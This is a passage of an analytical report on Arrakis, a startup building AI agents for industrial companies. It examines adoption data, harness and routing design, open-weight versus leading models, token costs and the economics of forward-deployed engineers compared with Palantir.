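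These percentages come from people, often senior ones, describing their own employers. A director may well say the company is "scaling" agents when only two departments have bought licences. The official surveys tend to give lower figures for AI use in general, partly because they include so many small firms. McKinsey's respondents are a poor guide to the average haulage company, but they may resemble the buyers Arrakis is after. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

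De Rycker's argument would be stronger if it used the figures for individual functions. In 2026, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. The figure for manufacturing was 3%, the lowest of the 11 functions. Part of the gap is unavoidable because McKinsey calculated the percentages over all respondents, including those in businesses such as banks that have no manufacturing. Among makers of cars, aircraft and computer chips, agents were more common in production and in the supply chain. Even allowing for this, agents on the factory side of a business were still unusual in mid-2026, which is the part of Arrakis's case that the data support best.

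### Why so many trials go nowhere

The most widely repeated number about failed AI projects is that 95% of pilots bring no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's NANDA project, which drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses and a review of public AI projects. For tools built for a particular task, the report found that 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded:

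5 ÷ 20 = 25%

A failure rate of 75% is still high, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The researchers also looked for a measurable financial effect within about six months of a pilot, which is a short time for a change in how a factory or purchasing department works.

Companies that haven't tried AI often see no use for it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the Census Bureau's survey, found that businesses with no plans to use AI most often call it "not applicable" to them. The second most common reason was not knowing what AI can do. In Britain, the ONS lists difficulty in finding a use, cost and lack of expertise as the main barriers. Some of these businesses are surely right that they don't need AI, and others have never been shown a use that fits. The surveys don't show how many businesses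 are in each group. Arrakis's market would be much larger if most are in the second.

Manufacturers have technical problems as well. The OECD's chapter, which drew on interviews with companies and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025, lists old IT systems, data held in separate programs, and operators who resist changes to a process. Predictive maintenance is particularly difficult because a model needs examples of breakdowns to learn from, and a well-run factory has few of them. A model that works on one type of machine also may not work on another.

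De Rycker blames data, governance and integration and says the technology isn't the main hurdle. The OECD's list only partly supports her view. Too few examples of a breakdown, or a model that fails on a different machine, are limits of the technology itself, and an engineer on site can't fix them by connecting systems. Her diagnosis is more convincing for purchasing and cash flow, because the agent mostly has to read documents and move data between programs.

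### Losses first, gains later

A company can get through all of this and still become less profitable for a while. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and co-authors worked with the Census Bureau to study industrial uses of AI in American factories, using data for 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve, in which performance drops after adoption and later rises above where it began. In the short run, factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable. They also held more half-finished goods, invested more in industrial robots and cut jobs.

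The half-finished goods suggest that AI disturbed the flow of work on the factory floor, perhaps because one stage sped up before the next could keep pace. A company that automates purchasing could have a similar problem if orders go out in two days but the warehouse still takes a week to book in the deliveries.

Older businesses suffered most of the losses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew more strongly afterwards. Adopters that closed are missing from those growth figures, so the upward part of the J looks somewhat better than the average adopter's experience.

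The study presents its evidence as causal, whereas Colajanni's is a correlation. But its data end in 2021, before companies had today's language models, and it covers AI used in core production, which disrupts a business much more than an agent that fills in a cash-flow spreadsheet. The study is a better guide to what could happen when Arrakis moves from head office into field operations. Customers there may have to accept a worse year before a better one, which would be a problem for Arrakis because its fees depend partly on results.

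### Does organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI has its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the models can do, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. In their view, a better model does little for a company that hasn't changed who approves an order or who is responsible when an agent gets one wrong.

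The history of factories supports Arrakis's view. EIG, an American policy research group, says electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. The first industrial robot went to work in 1961, and by 2021 only 12% of American manufacturing establishments had any. McKinsey's 2026 results also fit, with about three-quarters of the organisations that gained most from AI having fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. Redesign may have caused the gains, but a well-managed company is also likely to be good at both redesigning workflows and using AI.

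The best argument against Kapoor and his co-authors is that AI can do some of the organisational work itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. A coding agent can write the connection between two old programs, which is one of the slowest parts of the last mile, and a better model needs fewer instructions and less checking. There are signs of this already. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents, and 38% of those in energy and materials, said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. AI adoption is also moving much faster than the adoption of motors or robots did. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

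However, adoption is easier to speed up than profit gains. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 points in a year, while the share of all respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at about 37%. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect this, but so would anyone who believes in the J-curve and thinks the gains are a year or two away, so one more flat year would not settle the disagreement.

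Arrakis benefits most if adopting AI is neither very slow nor very easy for industrial companies. If organisations change very slowly, its customers will need plenty of help, but each project will take a long time and Arrakis will struggle to grow. If coding agents soon handle most of the integration, a large shipping or energy company may decide to do the work with its own staff. Lieven Van der Veken, a McKinsey partner, writes that leaders who used to look for an outside partner now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves.

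## Can cheaper open-weight models do the work of the leading ones?

Open-weight models can already do the work of the leading ones on many routine tasks. In some published tests, an open-weight model matches a slightly older model from a leading supplier at a third of the cost or less. Quintanilla told Kahn that Arrakis's setup gives two to four times better quality while cutting token costs by roughly 70%. The cost figure is believable, although anyone who waits about six months can get much the same discount as prices fall. The quality figure depends on a comparison that Arrakis has not described.

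### From a leading model to a cheaper one

Once the first version of an agent works on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, Arrakis moves the customer to an open-weight model from Mistral or, if the customer permits, from a Chinese supplier. It surrounds the new model with what Quintanilla calls a "fat harness", a large amount of software that gives the model data and tools and checks its work.

Starting with the expensive model makes sense. If an agent fails on one of the best models available, the fault is probably in the data, the instructions or the connections to other software. If it fails on a weaker model, the engineers can't tell whether to fix the system or change the model.

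Before switching models, someone has to collect examples of good output. Kahn doesn't mention this step, but without it the engineers would be guessing whether the new model is good enough. In the invented port-visit example, they could keep 300 emails from port agents, along with the spreadsheet lines that the operators approved, then run the new model on the same emails and count how many lines match. Operators already correct the output as part of their normal work, so a customer that has used the first version for a few months already has the material for a decent test.

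### What the harness does

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness by its control over what information the model receives, how the system carries out the model's actions, and when a run ends. Quintanilla hasn't listed the parts of his harness, but most harnesses have some version of the following parts, which the port visit can illustrate.

Retrieval finds the company data the model needs and adds it to the model's input. Here that would be the port agent's earlier invoices and the rule about paying 80% in advance. Tools let the model look up the ship's arrival date and write a line to the spreadsheet. Ordinary code often checks the output and can test whether the two payments add up to the estimate. If they don't, the harness returns the error to the model and has it try again. After two or three failures, the harness stops and passes the case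 to a person.

That someone can be a person or a more expensive model. Sending each case to the cheapest model that can handle it is called routing, and *SWE-Router* (2026) sets out the usual rule. The router estimates each model's chance of success, r, and its cost, c, and picks the cheap model (1) over the strong one (2) when

r₁ − λc₁ > r₂ − λc₂

The factor λ converts dollars into chances of success. Suppose the cheap model succeeds 90% of the time at 2 cents a task and the strong one 96% of the time at 29 cents. The strong model costs 27 cents more per task and avoids six failures in every hundred, so it is the better choice when a failure costs more than $4.50 (0.27 ÷ 0.06), as many mistakes in a purchasing department do.

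The estimates are hard to make in advance. An email about a late delivery looks simple until the agent opens the order and finds that the supplier has split it into three shipments. *SWE-Router* therefore uses an agent's first few steps, which often reveal a difficulty that the request doesn't show.

### How tuning differs

Tuning changes the model's parameters, while a harness leaves them alone, as *Self-Harness* (2026) stresses in its definition. For example, a model trained further on a customer's past purchase orders and the decisions its buyers made tends to produce similar decisions by itself. This can save tokens, because the model no longer needs pages of instructions each time. But a rule learned this way isn't easy to find among the model's parameters, whereas a person can read the same rule in a harness and delete it in a minute.

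Articul8, an American company that sells AI to energy companies and manufacturers, adapted Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in three steps, according to AWS's *Articul8 AI bridges the industrial expertise gap with specialized Llama 4 models* (2026). It trained the model first on technical and scientific texts, then on worked examples, and finally by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and uses the scores to adjust it. The resulting model scored 88% on Articul8's own energy benchmark. A company's own benchmark tends to suit its product, and AWS, which published this account, rented out the computers for the project.

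Two papers found that tuned models outperformed general-purpose ones, though in both cases the researchers had tuned the winning model themselves and the competitors were old. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) tuned a model with only 350 million parameters to call software tools. It passed 77.6% of a standard test, against 26.0% for a ChatGPT baseline. That threefold improvement is in the middle of Quintanilla's range, but only the small model had been trained specifically for this kind of task. On *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,756 tasks in business software, a tuned open-weight model completed 56.9% of tasks after reinforcement learning and 50.6% after training on worked examples alone. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, completed 47.6%. The researchers who tuned the open-weight model also built the benchmark.

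Small tuned models suit agents because many of an agent's steps are alike. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a small model could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three agent systems make to large models. A model with 7 billion parameters would also be 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. But for a company of 15 people, a good harness is probably a more practical place to start.

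### Two to four times better than what?

Arrakis has not said which task its quality claim is based on, how it measured quality or which model it used for comparison. It is also unclear whether that model had the same harness. The Next Web repeats both figures without these details.

The measure matters because a success rate can't exceed 100%, so an agent whose success rate quadruples must have started at 25% or below. The claim is easier to believe if it refers to errors. An agent that improves from 80% to 95% makes five errors per hundred tasks instead of 20, which someone could fairly call a fourfold improvement.

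The choice of comparison matters even more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on fixing 100 real software faults. They ran each model twice under each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one selected relevant text for the model, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked every step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

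| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

With the full harness on both models, GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5.4 by two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. The harness helped the closed model, GPT-5.4, too, so the lead is 10.5 points if only GLM-5.1 gets the full harness. The largest improvement in the table, between GLM-5.1 without the full harness and GLM-5.1 with it, is about 25%, far less than a doubling.

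Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, so the choice of model was unlikely to affect the results much. Their result is a good reason to build a harness, but it doesn't show that a harness can close a large gap between models.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, found a wider spread of scores. The open-weight Qwen3.6-35B solved between 66.6% and 79.3% of the tasks, depending on which of four harnesses it used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 69.8% to 92.3%. Qwen in its best harness beat Claude in its worst by 9.5 points, but trailed by 13 points when each used its best. GLM-5.1, which gained 13 points from the full harness in the previous experiment, changed by less than one point here.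 An improvement on one customer's task therefore only weakly predicts an improvement on the next customer's.

Changing the setup can double a model's score when the first setup suits the task badly. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested three ways of connecting models to business software on 729 tasks. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B completed 23.4% of them when it chose from a list of ready-made tools, 25.0% when it clicked through web pages, and 46.1% when it could write commands and short programs. The highest score was almost twice the lowest, but still below those of the leading models in the same test. Zhang and colleagues also cite a leaderboard on which GPT-5 solved 12% of a set of programming tasks with a general-purpose harness and 46% with one made for programming.

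Quintanilla's range is therefore possible if Arrakis compared its finished system with a bare model or a poor first version, but very unlikely if it compared the system with the leading model in an equally good harness. Customers should care mostly about the second comparison, because they could ask Arrakis to build the harness and keep the leading model in it.

### Is a fat harness better than a thin one?

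More software around the model doesn't always help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of programming tasks with a harness of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a far larger one. Zhang and colleagues mention that the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

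Weaker models may need more support from their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which they were more sensitive to the choice of harness than strong models were. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern within the Qwen family, where a full-featured harness added about six points to an older model's score but only 2.7 to a newer one's. The pattern was less regular for other models, and the paper suggests that very weak models can't make use of a complicated harness.

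If this holds generally, the harness that makes today's open-weight models good enough will be worth less as those models improve. Zhang and colleagues disagree, pointing out that Anthropic redesigned its programming agent's harness as its models improved but did not remove it. Both views could be right, because a company will always need permissions, records and access to its own data, which no model can supply, but it may no longer need so many retries and reminders.

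*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found in its experiments that an optimised harness raised the agent's overall success rate but left it less able to solve the harder problems. An industrial customer that looks only at the average could miss this loss on the harder cases, which are often the expensive ones.

### Cheaper models in direct comparison

*AgentFloor* (2026) provides the closest match to Arrakis's cost claim. It compared Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B with GPT-5 on 30 tasks that required tools. Over 270 paired runs, the two models' success rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5 cost 3.3 cents per completed task. Gemma was about 15 times cheaper on a desktop computer the user owned and about three times cheaper on a rented processor. The saving on the rented processor was about 67%, close to Quintanilla's 70%.

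However, both models succeeded only about 60% of the time, so neither was reliable. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

The leading models are still far ahead on difficult work. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a November test in which agents directly rewrite the parameters of language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and the best open-weight model scored 7.5. The open-weight models tested were fairly small, and purchasing departments don't need this skill, but the test shows how quickly parity can disappear when tasks get harder.

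Routing seems to offer a compromise, with smaller savings. *AgentRouter* (2026) tested four existing routers on 2,400 agent runs of four to 12 steps each. Compared with using the strongest model throughout, the routers cut costs by 31% to 53%, well short of 70%, and completed 94% to 98% as many tasks. The test used models from 2024, when cheap models were much weaker, so a router could probably send more of the work to cheap models today.

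The experiment most like Arrakis's own projects is *CFAgentBench* (2026), which gave 40 construction-finance tasks to three agents running on open-weight models. Each agent attempted each task five times. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of single attempts but got only 38% of the tasks right all five times. A finance department does the same jobs every month, so the second figure better reflects what it would experience. The three agents did worst on tasks that people finish quickly, such as holding back a payment, and none of them got any of those tasks right all five times.

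### What a 70% saving is worth

The prices in *CFAgentBench* suggest that 70% may understate the saving. Its 200 runs together used about 10 million tokens, which cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. At Anthropic's list prices, they would have cost about $12 on its small Haiku 4.5 model and $57 on Opus 4.8. Even the most expensive open-weight model tested was therefore about 75% cheaper than Haiku 4.5.

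Arrakis's figure may be lower because every retry and check in a fat harness is another call to the model, which uses more tokens. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much per token and the harness triples the number of tokens, the bill falls by 70%. Some hard cases may also still go to the expensive model.

The harness could also account for part of the saving. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a study in which some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, though they all solved a similar number of tasks. A customer might therefore save a lot by improving the harness and continuing to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

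Prices are falling quickly anyway. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. A 70% cut is equivalent to a few months of that:

- 1 ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 3.3, so the old cost is 3.3 times the new one
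- ln 3.3 ÷ ln 13 = 0.47 years, or a little under six months

Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. The same cut takes about three months then and about nine months two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, which means the same cut takes six to nine months. All of these figures are for benchmarks in subjects like mathematics and science. The price of a finished business task, which includes checks and human approval, probably falls more slowly.

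Much of the decline comes from the companies that Arrakis moves its customers away from. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that the cost of GPT-5.4's level of performance fell 13-fold in four months. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that such cuts make open-weight models less of a threat to the leading suppliers than they seem, because leading models are becoming "smarter and cheaper". Open-weight models are getting cheaper too, so the 70% gap may well persist, but the saving in dollars will be much smaller.

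Yet customers have reason to worry about token costs. Companies' AI bills have tripled even as the price per token fell, according to Fortune (2026), because agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot. The figure appears in an article about a startup that sells cheaper computing for agents, but the explanation fits how agents work.

In *CFAgentBench*, Opus 4.8 cost about 27 cents more per run than the most expensive open-weight model. A buyer paid $40 an hour earns that in 24 seconds, so even a little extra checking would cancel the saving. Switching to the cheaper model is worthwhile for high-volume work where mistakes do little harm or ordinary code can catch them.

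### The cost of switching

Suppose a customer spends $20,000 a month on tokens and the switch cuts that by $14,000. Two engineers need six weeks to make the switch, which costs $60,000 at $1,000 a day each. If the saving stays constant, the customer recovers that cost in a little over four months.

But the saving won't be constant if the customer could otherwise have moved to cheaper models from its old supplier. If market prices fall 13-fold a year and the workload stays the same, the monthly saving drops to about $1,100 after a year. The total over all future months is then

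$14,000 × 12 ÷ ln 13 ≈ $65,500

which barely covers the engineers. Customers whose workloads grow quickly will do much better, and those that spend $2,000 a month should probably leave the model alone. Arrakis hasn't disclosed whether it or the customer pays for the tokens, so it is also unclear who benefits.

The engineers spend much of their time testing, because a harness that works well with one model may not work well with another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four open-weight models followed a bank's rules of conduct, using 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its answers, and 82.1% when it had to find the rules through a search tool. A DeepSeek model did about equally well in every harness. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others fell just short of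 statistical significance. Even so, it would be reckless for a company to change the model behind an agent with access to payments without repeating its tests.

Hosting can use up the rest of the saving. The rented processor in *AgentFloor* cost $2.50 an hour, or roughly $1,800 a month if run continuously. If a customer keeps it busy for only a third of those hours, Gemma's threefold cost advantage over GPT-5 is gone. Some companies sell access to open-weight models by the token, so customers don't pay for idle machines, but their data then goes to an outside company again.

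### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index. The difference was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown from about three months in October 2025.

More recent results cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and a gap of about seven months in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months.

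The gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not. A shipping company's cash-flow spreadsheet is more like a private test, so Arrakis's customers should expect the longer delay.

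A delay of this length suits Arrakis's method quite well. If a project starts on a leading model in January and the engineers are ready to switch in the autumn, the open-weight models available by then may be about as good as the model they started with. The customer misses the leading models' improvements since January, but that matters little if the agent already did its job properly then.

### Choice of supplier and control of data

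Companies have reasons besides cost to want a model they can replace. Quintanilla told Kahn about a Swiss executive whose advisers had recommended Microsoft's Copilot, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. The executive now wants "someone who is able to route me to the best provider". A company that ties its purchasing agents to one model also has little bargaining power when the model's supplier raises prices or withdraws an old version.

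However, the more closely engineers fit a harness to one model, the worse it may work with others. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that was built around one model and scored lower with another. A model-agnostic design therefore lets a customer switch models, but only after some work.

It also shifts some of the dependence to Arrakis. The harness would hold the customer's rules, its connections to old software and its record of good output. A customer that could replace the model in a week would still be tied to Arrakis if it couldn't run the harness on its own. Arrakis hasn't published what a customer keeps when a contract ends.

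De Rycker says data and intellectual property stay with the customer and "are never used for third-party model training". That wording leaves room for Arrakis to train its own models on what it learns from a customer. Arrakis may not intend to do this, but its engineers are supposed to turn one customer's solution into a product for all of them, so a careful buyer would want the contract to specify what Arrakis may reuse and who owns a model it has tuned on the buyer's records.

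During the first stage of a project, while the agent uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the text it processes normally goes to that supplier or a cloud company. The customer can have full control of its data only after the switch to an open-weight model, and only if it runs that model on its own computers or in a private part of a cloud service, as Articul8's customers do. A company that can't let any data leave would have to skip the first stage.

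According to VentureBeat, Mistral wants to serve companies that refuse to give their most sensitive data to the big American cloud companies. Mistral AI (2026) announced a 10-megawatt data centre south of Paris for running models. Mistral also sells directly to manufacturers, so it both supplies Arrakis and competes with it.

Kahn doesn't explain why some customers refuse Chinese models. Sending data to a Chinese company's online service would put it within reach of the Chinese authorities. Downloading the model and running it in Europe avoids that, because the parameters alone can't send anything back. But a buyer still can't easily rule out that training has left hidden behaviour in the model, and an aerospace company with defence contracts may have customers who won't accept that risk.

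Refusing Chinese models narrows the choice considerably. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released eight months earlier, scored 140.8. The top open-weight model in Epoch's October cybersecurity ranking was also Chinese. There are newer American options, such as Trinity from the startup Arcee. NVIDIA, whose chips Arcee uses, says Trinity costs about $0.90 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the price of leading closed models that perform comparably as agents. A customer that accepts only Western models can probably still save 70% on tokens, but Arrakis would have fewer good models to choose from and might have to send more of the difficult cases to OpenAI or Anthropic.

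## Can engineers on site and fees tied to results make a profitable business?

Palantir has shown that a company can send engineers to its customers and become very profitable, but this took about 20 years. By mid-2020 it had lost almost $4 billion in total. It is less clear whether fees tied to results can also be profitable. They help a young supplier win cautious customers, but the supplier has to pay its engineers even when a project misses its target.

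### From Palantir to OpenAI

The role of forward-deployed engineer began at Palantir, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. The company started in 2003 with software for American intelligence agencies. These agencies can't send their data to a supplier's office, which is presumably one reason the engineers went to them. The engineers later worked on site at companies too. Anjor Kanekar, who did the job for seven years, says he worked on an Airbus final assembly line.

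Forward-deployed engineers build software for customers and often help to sell it. If a customer doubts that a product will work with its systems, the sales team may offer an engineer to make it work. Palantir expects its engineers to spend about a quarter of their time on site. At OpenAI the share is about half, and around 80% in Japan, according to *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), which draws on an interview with Colin Jarvis, the head of OpenAI's team.

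Jarvis described a project in Japan to move a customer's old applications to newer technology. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what matters most to them, the next turning the answers into tests, and another writing the code for the move. When the model kept making simple mistakes, the engineers tried to identify the exact kind of task that caused trouble, such as translating COBOL, an old programming language, into Java, so that OpenAI's researchers could add training examples and improve the model for every customer.

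Code written for one customer can also become part of the shared product. Suppose an engineer writes a connection to one shipping company's accounting program. The first version contains that company's account numbers and its name for each ship. To make it reusable, someone has to turn these into settings, write tests and take over the maintenance. The first customer's connection might take three weeks to build, and the next customer's two days. OpenAI has a separate team for this work. According to its job advertisement *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, an engineer on that team joins customer projects to help build "reusable abstractions", meaning parts that other projects can use.

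Jarvis wants his engineers to make themselves unnecessary. If a customer needs them again for the same problem, he usually takes that as a sign they didn't fully solve it. A consultancy that charges by the hour has less reason to think this way.

### How Palantir's margins changed

Palantir first published detailed accounts in 2020, before it listed on the stock exchange. The table combines figures from its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020) and its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025. The operating margins before 2024 are calculated from the published revenue and losses.

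| Share of revenue | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 72% | 67% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| Contribution margin | 14% | 21% | 48% | 60% | 66% |
| Operating margin | −105% | −78% | −35% | 11% | 32% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, such as cloud computing and support staff. Contribution margin also subtracts sales and marketing costs, but Palantir does not subtract the cost of shares it gives to employees. Operating margin subtracts all costs except interest and taxes.

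Palantir's gross margin was already close to a software company's in 2018, which made the company look less dependent on labour than it was. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) pointed out that sales and marketing cost $450 million in 2019, almost the entire gross profit of $500 million. Palantir counts the engineers who run pilots under sales and marketing, so much of the work of fitting the product to a new customer did not reduce the gross margin. If Arrakis's accounts become available, it would be worth checking where the company records the same work.

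New customers were very expensive for Palantir. Its first phase with a customer was mostly pilots run at its own expense. In 2019, it took in only $0.6 million from customers in that phase and lost $65.4 million on them. The same customers paid $18.8 million in the first half of 2020, and Palantir still lost $13.9 million on them. Almost a quarter of its 2019 revenue came from a second group, customers who paid more than $100,000 a year but cost Palantir more than they brought in. Revenue from older, larger accounts had to cover the losses on both groups.

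Palantir says much of the improvement came from its software, which let fewer engineers install and manage the product in less time. Getting a customer started took an average of 14 days in the second quarter of 2020, less than a fifth of the time it took a year earlier. Connecting a company's software for orders, stock and accounts took "as few as 4 days", down from "as many as 45". That compares the best case in one year with the worst case in another, so the typical saving was probably smaller.

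The costs support Palantir's explanation. From the first half of 2019 to the first half of 2020, revenue rose 49%, while the combined cost of delivery, sales and marketing, excluding stock pay, fell from about $269 million to $250 million. Less travel during the pandemic may have helped, but revenue continued to grow faster than costs for years afterwards. From 2019 to 2025, revenue grew sixfold and these costs, this time including stock pay, grew less than threefold. Even if Palantir counted stock pay in its contribution margin, the margin would have risen from 7% to 59%.

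Larger contracts also helped. Palantir's 20 biggest customers paid an average of $24.8 million in 2019 and $93.9 million in 2025. An engineer who adds a second department at an existing customer already knows the people and the data, so earning the extra revenue takes less work.

Palantir's growth has since accelerated, with revenue up 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). But Palantir is often cited because it succeeded. Governments supplied 54% of its revenue in 2025, and investors funded it through losses that would have put most startups out of business. Its accounts show that margins can rise a long way from a poor start, but not how often this happens.

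### Is it really a consultancy?

Sceptics say a company like Arrakis is a consultancy with better software. A consultancy needs roughly twice the staff to double its revenue, whereas a software company can sell another copy at little cost. If every shipping company has its own spreadsheet and every manufacturer its own purchasing rules, each new customer needs new work, and the supplier can grow only as fast as it hires. Investors pay much less for that kind of growth than for a software company's.

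Orosz agrees that the roles of consultant and engineer can overlap. Some companies that advertise for forward-deployed engineers mainly want someone to help customers set up and maintain the product. Quintanilla told Kahn that Arrakis solves problems "with software and human as key enablers", while consulting firms rely on people alone.

One argument that this business can be profitable is that engineers can reuse parts of each project in the next. This is most convincing for connections to business software, since many companies buy that software from the same few suppliers. It is weaker for rules specific to one business. An aircraft maker can't use a port agent's payment terms, although it might be able to use the same program to store and test its own rules.

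The other reply is that AI now writes much of the code. How much this saves depends on how the engineers spend their time. Galileo Research (2026), in a note on the economics of such startups, puts about 60% of the advertised jobs in a "builder" category, where coding takes up 70% to 90% of the work. Take a project of 100 working days in which AI makes coding four times as fast:

- With 80 days of coding: 80 ÷ 4 + 20 = 40 days
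- With 50 days of coding: 50 ÷ 4 + 50 = 62.5 days

In the second case, the project would still take at least 50 days even if coding were instant, because the engineers have to interview the staff, get permissions and check the results. Better coding tools will soon stop helping much for a supplier that spends half its time in meetings at the customer's offices. These tools also help competitors and the customer's own programmers, so customers will probably get part of any saving as lower prices.

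### Edra and the work that coding tools don't reach

Edra, an American startup, is trying to automate some of the remaining work. Its founders ran forward-deployed AI engineering together at Palantir. According to Axios' *Former Palantir execs raise $30M for new startup*, their software uses a company's records to work out instructions for AI agents. Users can then correct the agents in plain English. Edra's chief executive, Eugen Alpeza, says an AI project needs a clear account of how a company wants things done, and that "no large organization actually has that".

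In the invented port-agent example, software like Edra's might have found the unwritten 80/20 payment split in a year of bank payments before the AI filled in its first line. An engineer would then have one fewer interview to do, and an operator would have one fewer correction to make.

But records don't show whether people did the right thing, so if buyers always skip the price comparison on Fridays, the software may learn that as a rule. It also can't find what people settled by phone. Edra's largest business is IT support, where employees describe each problem in writing and support staff record the solution. A warehouse or shipyard usually keeps much less detailed records, so the method may not work as well for Arrakis's customers. Edra's $30 million in funding shows that investors like the idea, but Axios doesn't report how much engineering time the method saves.

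### Three people per customer

Arrakis has about three people per customer, including managers and platform staff, which isn't unusual. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立"FDE公司"*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with a customer for months to years. OpenAI can afford to earn little on these engineers because the customer goes on to buy its models, while Arrakis has to cover the cost of its engineers from its fees.

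Whether three people are too many depends on what the customer pays. If an employee costs $200,000 a year with taxes and overheads, a figure assumed here for illustration, three cost $600,000. A customer that pays $1 million a year then leaves $400,000 for computing, travel and profit, while one that pays $500,000 leaves Arrakis with a $100,000 loss even before computing and travel. Palantir's average customer paid about $4.7 million in 2025 ($4,475 million ÷ 954 customers), far more than three engineers would cost. Arrakis hasn't published its average.

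At the same ratio, the planned 45 employees could serve 15 customers, and 100 customers would need 300 employees. To do better, Arrakis first has to free its engineers from finished projects. Suppose each live system takes up 10% of one engineer's time, because the customer changes a program or a supplier starts sending invoices in a new format. An engineer with ten live systems then has no time for new ones. If a central team can repair most faults for all customers at once, and each system then takes only 2% of an engineer's time, the limit rises to 50 systems. Palantir did something like this when, in a year, it raised the number of software upgrades its engineers could manage each week from 20,000 to more than 41,000.

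Arrakis would probably also have to concentrate on fewer industries. Its five customers may be in five different industries, which would make it hard to reuse work from one for another. A second shipping company would need much of what the first one needed, and an engineer who already knows how ships' bills work would ask better questions. Jarvis likes to mix experts with newcomers, who are more likely to challenge how an industry does things, but he has about 140 people to choose from.

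Hiring will make the ratio look worse for a while. If Arrakis triples its staff, two out of three employees will be new, and the experienced third will have to train them while serving customers. A better measure of progress is how many engineer-weeks similar projects take from signing the contract to having the agent in production. If the fifth purchasing project takes as many engineer-weeks as the first, the sceptics are right about Arrakis.

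### How the outcome-based fee works

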